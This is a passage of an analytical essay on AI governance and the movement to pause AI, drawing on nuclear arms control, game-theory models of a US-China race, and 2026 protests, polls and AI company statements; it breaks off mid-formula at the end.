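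| **Physical parts that someone can control** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The American government paid for much of the internet's early development and then left private organisations to run it, which Vermeer considers close to the best case for that approach. He treats encryption as a warning. The National Security Agency tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and academics cooperated for a while but stopped as banks and online shops came to need the same technology. Determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that experts were still finding in 2023.

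Genetic engineering is the most encouraging case for people who want a pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere complied. The Asilomar conference of 1975 agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed. Vermeer attributes this success to a small group of researchers who agreed about the risk, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risks of AI. He mentions that Soviet delegates joined the consensus at Asilomar, but their agreement didn't bind their government, which was expanding a secret biological weapons programme at the time. That programme also casts doubt on the "No" for military uses in the table, although Vermeer says the entry describes policy at the time of Asilomar.

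His conclusion depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, nuclear institutions may be a useful model. If it poses little danger, governments could mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he would take genetic engineering, which relies on shared norms, as a model and try to avoid the mistakes made with encryption.

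As of late 2026, only a few companies can afford to build the best AI models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. But about three months after a leading model comes out, anyone can download one about as good. Rules about building new models can therefore borrow from arms control, but rules about published models have to work even if everyone has them.

### Nuclear institutions and public influence

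Horowitz and Kahn argue against an "IAEA for AI" and would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their essay doesn't discuss protest, but public pressure helped give the FDA its modern form. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and after the outcry Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. So a reader could accept Horowitz and Kahn's argument and still expect public action to change AI's course, through ordinary regulators instead of a treaty.

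AI models are easy to copy and there is no clear threshold, which makes a treaty harder to write and enforce. These differences are mainly reasons not to base AI institutions on nuclear ones. Voters can still get a law passed, and employees can still refuse to work on a project.

AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which makes public pressure harder to build because people are less likely to organise against a danger that experts still dispute. AI may also develop too quickly for a movement that needs ten years to grow. It divides the public in a way that nuclear fallout never did, because many of the people a campaign hopes to recruit find AI useful and use it every day.

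Control over chips matters both for a treaty and for what a national movement can achieve. The companies that Horowitz and Kahn identify as dominating the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, all democracies. As long as those countries can withhold the best chips, a movement that wins there can affect AI everywhere. If Chinese manufacturers catch up in the 2030s, the same movement could win all its demands at home but have much less effect on AI worldwide.

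## Whether restraint can hold between rival states

Opponents of a halt to AI development often argue that it would only help China. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, answered that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which planned to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

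A country that stops AI development alone loses ground to a rival that continues. Public pressure could make a one-sided stop more likely, because Americans can march and vote against what their companies are doing, while people in China mostly can't. But many AI campaigners want an agreement that binds both countries, so the harder question is whether two governments that distrust each other would keep it.

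### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by building whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. In an assurance game, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and builds only if it fears the other will. The table shows how one country ranks the four outcomes.

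| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | Prisoner's dilemma: second best. Assurance game: best | Worst in both games |
| **Country builds** | Prisoner's dilemma: best. Assurance game: second best | Third best in both games |

The two games differ only in whether a country would rather build alone or have nobody build. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to cheat, so an agreement needs a penalty. Trading partners can often punish cheating by retaliating the following year, but a country that won a decisive lead with superintelligence might never face retaliation. In an assurance game, an agreement mainly needs each side to be confident that the other will comply.

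Which game the two countries are in depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. A country whose rival holds back faces the same choice as the single builder discussed earlier. It gains $V$ if it builds and keeps control, loses $L$ if it builds and loses control, and gets 0 if it doesn't build. It therefore does best to hold back when $q$, the chance of losing control, is above $V/(V+L)$, which is again 10 per cent if $V = 10$ and $L = 90$. Building alone is worth 5 at a risk of 5 per cent, which tempts each country to do it, but −10 at a risk of 20 per cent.

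A country that holds back while its rival builds is still exposed to the danger, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both of them. Suppose that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, and that two countries that both race are equally likely to win. At a risk of 20 per cent, the payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 0 | −26 |
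| **Country builds** | −10 | −18 |

A country that would never start this race still has a good reason to join it, because joining scores −18 and staying out scores −26. Joining stops making sense only if it makes the race much more dangerous, for instance because both sides start skipping safety tests. In this example, joining would have to raise the risk from 20 per cent to more than about 29 per cent.

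Governments have to act on their estimates of $q$. If the true risk is 20 per cent but Beijing thinks it is 5 per cent, Beijing will build, and Washington will then do better to build too, even if its own estimate is right. Both governments could put the risk at 20 per cent and still race if each thought the other's estimate was lower.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least

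$$\frac{(1-q)V}{qL}$$

A government that put the risk at 11 per cent would need to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. At 20 per cent it would need to be 44 per cent sure, and at 30 per cent only 26 per cent. So campaigners who convince a government that the danger is greater also reduce how much it needs to trust its rival. They would have to convince both governments, though, because Washington's alarm makes Beijing more likely to hold back only if Beijing notices it and believes it.

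### The moratorium paper

Roussel and his colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, wrote a more detailed model to answer the claim that racing is always in a country's interest. One country is ahead and the other behind. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with no risk. Racing makes a country more likely to win. A country agrees to pause alongside its rival if

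$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

Here $C$ is how bad losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. $W$, from 0 to 1, is how much the winner gains over the loser. $s$ is the 85 per cent chance that a country stays in control if it wins by racing, and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. $P$ is the chance that the rival wins if both pause.

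In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched countries, with low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$), both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game (the paper calls it "Trust"), where each would pause if it expected the other to pause. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each country is less sure that racing would help it win.

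In a fourth situation, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. A country that is behind will probably lose an orderly contest, so it has more to gain from taking risks. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader would then always be willing to pause alongside its rival, but the laggard would agree only if losing control were at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Because American companies are ahead, the model implies that Beijing would be harder to persuade than Washington.

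That result depends on the model's definition of a pause. When both countries pause, one of them still wins the contest, but does so safely, so the leader gives up very little. A ban with no end date would deny the leader that win, and nothing in the model shows that Washington would accept one. Roussel and his colleagues also assume that both governments know how bad losing control would be, and they acknowledge that differing beliefs could change the result. Their figure of 15 per cent is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, which would support many other figures equally well.

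They also argue that governments increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration later removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. The paper refutes the claim that racing must always be in a country's interest, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what governments will do.

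### A case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, doubts that slowing down would be safer. In her essay for a RAND collection written with colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger comes before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. During that period neither country knows what the other can do, so they may miscalculate. A faster and more open race might be more stable. If she is right, a long moratorium could prolong the most dangerous period, though inspections would remove some of the uncertainty.

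Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks the speed is dangerous because companies that are racing already cut corners on safety and security. His argument seems stronger, since competitors have little reason to race as openly as Kreps describes. Openness might not help either, because *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams competing to build advanced AI and found that knowing more about one another's progress could make the teams take more risks.

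James Fearon, another contributor, argues that AGI would not let a country safely destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal, so the loser of the race could still deter an attack. This would make $W$ smaller and restraint easier. But Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points out that a government might attack first if it merely believed that its rival was about to gain that ability. Both arguments could be right, in which case it would be useful for leaders in Washington and Beijing to hear Fearon's before either government comes to believe this about the other.

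### The war that did not come

Rival states have kept to some limits with very little trust and no treaty. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said nuclear war within ten years was a mathematical certainty unless countries cut their arsenals. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, recalled in his 2005 Nobel lecture that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

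Schelling thought countries held back because they had come to treat nuclear weapons as different in kind from all others. This distinction is useful because it is simple. *Arms and Influence* (1966) makes the same point about poison gas, which armies in Europe mostly did not use in the Second World War. Enemies can follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large ordinary one, but using it would break a rule that everyone recognises. Each year without nuclear war made the rule stronger. Nina Tannenwald's nuclear taboo depends partly on moral revulsion, but Schelling's rule can work between leaders who feel none, as long as each expects the other to follow it.

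Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, gave a simpler explanation in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*: "It was luck that prevented nuclear war." On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped small explosives near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

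We can't tell how much of the eighty years without nuclear war was luck. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2 per cent, so Snow was almost certainly too pessimistic. But at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 45 per cent. The world may have been fairly safe, or it may have avoided war at roughly even odds.

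Even if luck played no part in it, the tradition Schelling described would be only a partial model for AI. It stopped governments from using nuclear weapons but not from building tens of thousands of them, whereas opponents of superintelligence want to stop it from being built at all. His point about simple rules still applies to AI. "No training runs above this size" is closer to "no gas" than "no dangerous models" is, because under a ban on dangerous models the two sides would argue about whether each model was dangerous.

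### How Western pressure reached Moscow

The freeze campaign had no real counterpart in the Soviet Union. In June 1982, the month of the large New York rally, a few people in Moscow founded an independent peace group to build trust between the United States and the Soviet Union. Within about two months the authorities had put one of the founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. The official Soviet peace committee did organise enormous rallies, but they opposed American missiles.

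Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes another route to influence, through networks of scientists and doctors from both sides that could reach Soviet leaders. One was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had met since 1957. Missile defence is one of the book's main cases. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Abrams (2001), in a review of the book, finds this account of scientists' influence convincing, though he was not neutral, having helped to lead one of the groups it covers, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Missile defences were also very expensive and didn't work well, which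 would have made them easier to give up.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that advocates of disarmament had considerable influence on Soviet policy towards nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. Only a few people decide policy in a centralised state, so most outsiders have little influence, but one who persuades a top leader may change policy quickly. After 1989 the advocates were freer to promote their ideas, but the government was less likely to carry them out.

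Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) put much more weight on economic decline, which gave Soviet leaders strong reasons to cut back regardless of what the scientists told them. The two explanations are compatible, because a failing economy can make a leader look for new ideas, and the physicists who later set up monitoring stations in Kazakhstan already had some to offer.

Western protests affected Moscow less directly. The freeze campaign made the same demand of both governments, so Soviet leaders could respond without appearing to surrender, and they could expect Western voters to notice. They could also exploit the campaign, since public pressure on only one side weakens that side in negotiations.

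In 1994 Fearon argued that democratic leaders can make more credible threats because voters punish those who back down. The same reasoning should apply to promises. If millions of Americans had voted for a halt to superintelligence, Beijing would have more reason to expect Washington to keep its word, and American journalists and employees would probably expose a secret project. Washington couldn't rely on Chinese voters or reporters in the same way, so it would depend more on inspections.

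### The way to Beijing

Scientists are probably the closest equivalent in China too. Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits on AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Three months later, Xi Jinping wrote him a letter praising his teaching and research. Yao therefore has some standing with the leadership, but the letter doesn't show that Xi shares his worries about AI.

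The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady overall relations, while the Americans were more interested in managing specific risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

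Trump and Xi revived them in May 2026, when Trump visited China and they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). They formally set it up during Xi's visit to Washington in September, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the dialogue different names. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology. The dialogue has no special mandate to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

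*Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had both rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

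Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports Xi saying more generally that the two countries should cooperate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

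The agreement Bessent described limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build it. The limit is also vague, closer to "some gas" than to "no gas". Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another, and human involvement could mean only that an officer takes a few seconds to approve a computer's list of targets. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but clearer.

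Public pressure probably didn't create the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, months before the wave of public warnings about AI that preceded the September summit. The pressure may have made the incident channel more attractive, since it let both leaders show they were doing something without giving anything up. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban less than two months later. But Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a test ban by then, and had been negotiating one for years.

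Xi has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, which gives Chinese scientists a safe way to raise the subject. Scientists outside China can support them with evidence about the risk and ways of checking compliance with an agreement. American campaigners have less direct influence on Beijing, but they could make an American offer of mutual restraint more likely and more believable. Washington has not made such an offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.

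## Whether the AI movement has what earlier movements had

American campaigners can help bring about an offer of mutual restraint only if politicians have a reason to listen to them. The campaigns that earlier governments listened to shared several advantages. Many people already shared the campaigners' worry, and the demand was simple enough to fit on a banner. The campaigns united groups that disagreed about other matters, had organisers in place before events brought in recruits, and had allies inside the institutions they wanted to change. Most also had years to do their work. The campaign to restrain AI held its first small protests in 2023, and by December 2026 it had only some of these advantages.

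### Widespread concern, low priority

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an American poll from September 2026 that asked about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

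The question about human control is easy to agree with because it leaves out what people might have to give up for it. That agreement may not extend to stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. People can hold both views if they want the AI they use to keep improving gradually. But a campaign to freeze AI asks for more than the people in the CBS poll wanted.

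Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that their top three priorities in late October were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Holly Elmore could still be right that Americans rank the danger from AI above abortion or guns. AI may become a higher priority if people come to see it as an economic issue. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), also from Gallup, found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

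The Democrats won control of Congress in November (The Economist/YouGov, 2026, table heading). This was hardly a vote on AI, since few Americans in the September poll thought either party was better at handling it.

Concern about AI was common before there was much of a movement. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) cites a British poll from that year by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, in which 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet protests in Britain drew a few dozen people at most for the next two years.

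### Crowds in the hundreds

Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch of PauseAI, said that only two people came to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Later protests were larger.

| Date | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | March in King's Cross, London | 300 at its peak |
| 17 September 2026 | Rally at a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
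| 20 October 2026 | "Freeze AI" walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | The same walkout, at a college north of New York | Dozens |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI's rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The figure of 1,000 is the least certain. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, and may be PauseAI's own estimate. On the size of the December march, the article agrees with *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), published in a socialist newspaper that had no obvious reason to make the crowd look small.

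Irreplaceable organised the October walkout in about fifty American cities and colleges, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). There seems to be no national count. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one college, and KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI. If an average of 25 to 100 people took part at each site, the total was about 1,250 to 5,000. These two sites may not be typical, but even the higher figure is about 0.5 per cent of the usual estimate of one million marchers in New York in 1982.

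Irreplaceable made that comparison itself. It told supporters on its website, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn", and said that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The missile treaty, however, came five years after the 1982 walkout.

Protesters can greatly overestimate the crowds at AI protests. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer on the February march, puts the crowd in the thousands. PauseAI (2026), which helped organise the march, claimed only "more than 300". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives a similar number for the peak, and 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

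Americans are still protesting about other issues, so the small AI crowds need another explanation. In October 2025 the organisers of the No Kings protests against Trump claimed more than seven million participants in No Kings' *From Rural Towns to City Blocks*. In Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), the German campaigner Benjamin Schmidt explained why he used to do nothing about AI. He thought that superintelligence was at least fifty years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. Many people who tell pollsters they are worried may still believe that other people will deal with it.

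### One slogan and many complaints

"Freeze AI Now" is as short as the nuclear freeze slogan but less exact. Randall Forsberg's call named the activities that both superpowers would stop. The walkout mainly targeted Congress, so its demand is easier to attack as one-sided. PauseAI wants an international treaty, but its immediate demand at the February march was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause.

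Pull The Plug, which organised the February march with PauseAI, doesn't necessarily want a pause. In *About Us*, the group writes that it is not "anti-AI" and asks the British government to let citizens' assemblies make binding decisions about the technology. Such an assembly might vote for a pause, or for cheaper AI in hospitals. *Let People Control AI*, the group's call for the December march, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and harm to minorities, but not human extinction.

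The American coalition Irreplaceable spans several causes, but most of its partners belong to the political left. It first listed 18 partners for its walkout and later 22, including National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED reports that leaders of national labour unions and civil rights organisations helped to found it. No church is on the list, although Pope Leo XIV has warned about AI since his election in 2025. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, had Catholic and evangelical supporters.

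Opponents of data centres may be the most useful partners, because they have local grievances that politicians already notice. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres were a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. A town that blocks a data centre makes AI slightly more expensive to build, but its residents may be satisfied if the company moves to the next county or stops using their water.

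Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the February marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Some of them would support a slowdown only until their own complaint was settled. Illustrators at the march, for example, complained that AI companies had taken their work. Companies could satisfy many of them by paying for it, and then train the same models. The test-ban movement lost supporters in much the same way after 1963.

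### September 2026

The AI movement had a trigger event in September 2026, although nobody had died. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. (Foot's newspaper shortened the period to "by the end of the decade", which would leave about four years.) Stories of AI agents hacking companies appeared at about the same time.

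The AI movement was ready to mobilise. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. The organisers held an emergency protest, which a volunteer described in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) covered a protest at Downing Street. But in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, Torrez counted only about two dozen protesters on 17 September (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

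If 20,000 people signed up in Britain and 1,000 attended the November rally, at most one in twenty of the new supporters came. That isn't a bad rate for people who had filled in an online form two months earlier. The nuclear freeze campaign had been holding town votes and local meetings for years when Reagan's officials frightened the public, and it could give new supporters something to do the same week.

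PauseAI has had little money to build anything similar. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its parent organisation could guarantee that money only until mid-2026. The branch had trained organisers at conferences and was starting local groups. Its plan for a mass movement explicitly depends on a serious but survivable AI disaster, after which it would bring a million marchers to Westminster. September was a milder test, but it suggests that PauseAI would gain names quickly but marchers only slowly.

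### Allies, and what pressure may have achieved

In Congress the movement's main allies are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed his resignation can't have caused it. Earlier campaigning, especially against data centres, could have contributed, since in December 2025 Sanders called for a national halt to building them, but he takes up such causes without much prompting. The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even with Democrats in control, either bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

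The movement's most effective allies so far have been employees of the companies it opposes. Irreplaceable's website quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote two days after Coxon resigned that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Street protest probably didn't cause these doubts, because the staff had seen models that the protesters hadn't. But each public statement makes it easier for other employees to speak, and public attention makes it harder for a company to ignore those who do.

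Their employers responded quickly. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI named losing control of the future to AI as one of two disasters to avoid. The February marchers had asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause, and a slower pace is at least a step in that direction. But the marchers can claim little of the credit, because most of the September rallies took place after these statements, and the Berlin one was partly a reaction to them. Pressure from staff, and the publicity it attracted, fits the timing much better.

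On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. They complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. This public action resembles the pressure on European supermarkets over GM food, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers. Anthropic also has particular reason to care about its reputation when it is about to sell shares to the public. But it had not changed any policy in response by early December.

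On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that they want to set the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, then

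$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and lower scores are better. Negotiators can use this score in an agreement because anyone with access to the model can calculate it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can gain abilities without getting better at predicting text. His criticism seems right, which would mean that companies could respect OpenAI's limit and still build the systems it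 is meant to prevent.

Public pressure plausibly helped produce this exchange. Axios had published its story about staff fears six days before the proposal, and the incoming Congress was likely to be more interested in regulation. OpenAI's leaders may also be sincerely worried, or may prefer to write the limits themselves rather than have Congress write them. Reagan's aides wanted to borrow the word "freeze" for similar reasons in 1982. Campaigners could reasonably treat the proposal as a concession once it binds a company that would rather not comply.

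The best example of a small result comes from Britain. Google DeepMind had promised to let the government's AI Security Institute test its models before release but, according to an article in *Time*, did not do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025 PauseAI published a letter of complaint signed by 63 British politicians, and a couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned that anyway, or may have been responding to the embarrassing article rather than the letter. Still, the letter asked a company to keep a specific promise that was easy to keep, and a small group can win that kind of request. The early access changed who tested the model, but probably not how fast Google developed it.

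### Money on the other side

The AI industry has far more money to spend than the movement. When the political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund's backers had committed more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. That is about 750 times what it costs to run PauseAI's British branch for a year. One of the backers was Greg Brockman, who fifteen months later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may want companies, not governments, to set limits.

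The AI industry is divided, as chemical companies were over GM crops. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money helps campaigners who want regulation, but also gives a leading AI company influence over which regulation they get.

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the companies' influence to grow. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), he points out that the leaders of AI companies have been selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and stand to gain enormously if they are right. He also warns that companies could use their AI systems to persuade the public, and mentions a case in which one apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Wealthy companies don't always win, as the German nuclear operators found,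 but AI companies also have products that millions of voters like using.

### How much time the campaign has

Barnett's paper is about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Reversible** (4) | Company influence; states refusing inspections |
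| **Difficult to reverse** (6) | Chips spreading too widely to track; society depending on AI |
| **Almost impossible to reverse** (5) | Better training methods; a dangerous model that already exists |

Improvements in training methods are the clearest example of how delay makes restrictions less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The model in the earlier invented example, which needs 300,000 chips, would need about 11,000 after three years at the lowest rate and only one or two at the highest. Restrictions on large data centres would still be useful at the lowest rate but of almost no use at the highest.

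A dangerous model would be hard to get rid of once someone had trained it. A few chips are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and the training process leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier to prevent such a model than to contain it.

Economic dependence on AI also reduces the opportunity for restraint, but more gradually. As companies, armies and households rely more on AI, restraint becomes more disruptive in the short term, and investors lose more if progress stops. Some people may also grow attached to AI companions and assistants. A halt that left existing models running would reduce these losses, though it would not compensate investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models. Barnett accepts that public support for restraint could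 grow if AI takes people's jobs, and Gallup's figures on workers' fears suggest that it might.

He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Acting early is sensible when mistakes are irreversible, but his claim is hard to test because the window would look the same whether it was about to close or would stay open for twenty years. His institute has also long wanted AI development to halt. The detailed mechanisms are more convincing than the suggestion of a deadline.

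Earlier campaigns differed greatly in how long they took.

| Campaign | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing in Kazakhstan | First meeting, February 1989 | Last test, October 1989 | 8 months |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg's call, April 1980 | Talks on long-range weapons, 1982 | 2 years |
| GM crops in Europe | First shipments, 1996 | Halt to approvals, 1999 | 3 years |
| Nuclear fallout | Bikini test, 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 years |
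| German nuclear power | 1970s | Final decision to close, 2011 | About 4 decades |

The AI movement is already more than three years old. One of its critics compared its growth with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, of when AI will outperform the best human experts at nearly all mental work. The critic took the forecast date to be February 2029, 26 months after December 2026. Only the first two results in the table came within 26 months, and one of those was the start of talks. Forecasts like this have been both too early and too late, but a campaign that needs nine years is taking a considerable risk.

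The British branch of PauseAI reports that its protests have doubled in size roughly every seven months. Starting from the 300 marchers of February 2026, that gives

$$\text{marchers after } t \text{ months} = 300 \times 2^{t/7}$$

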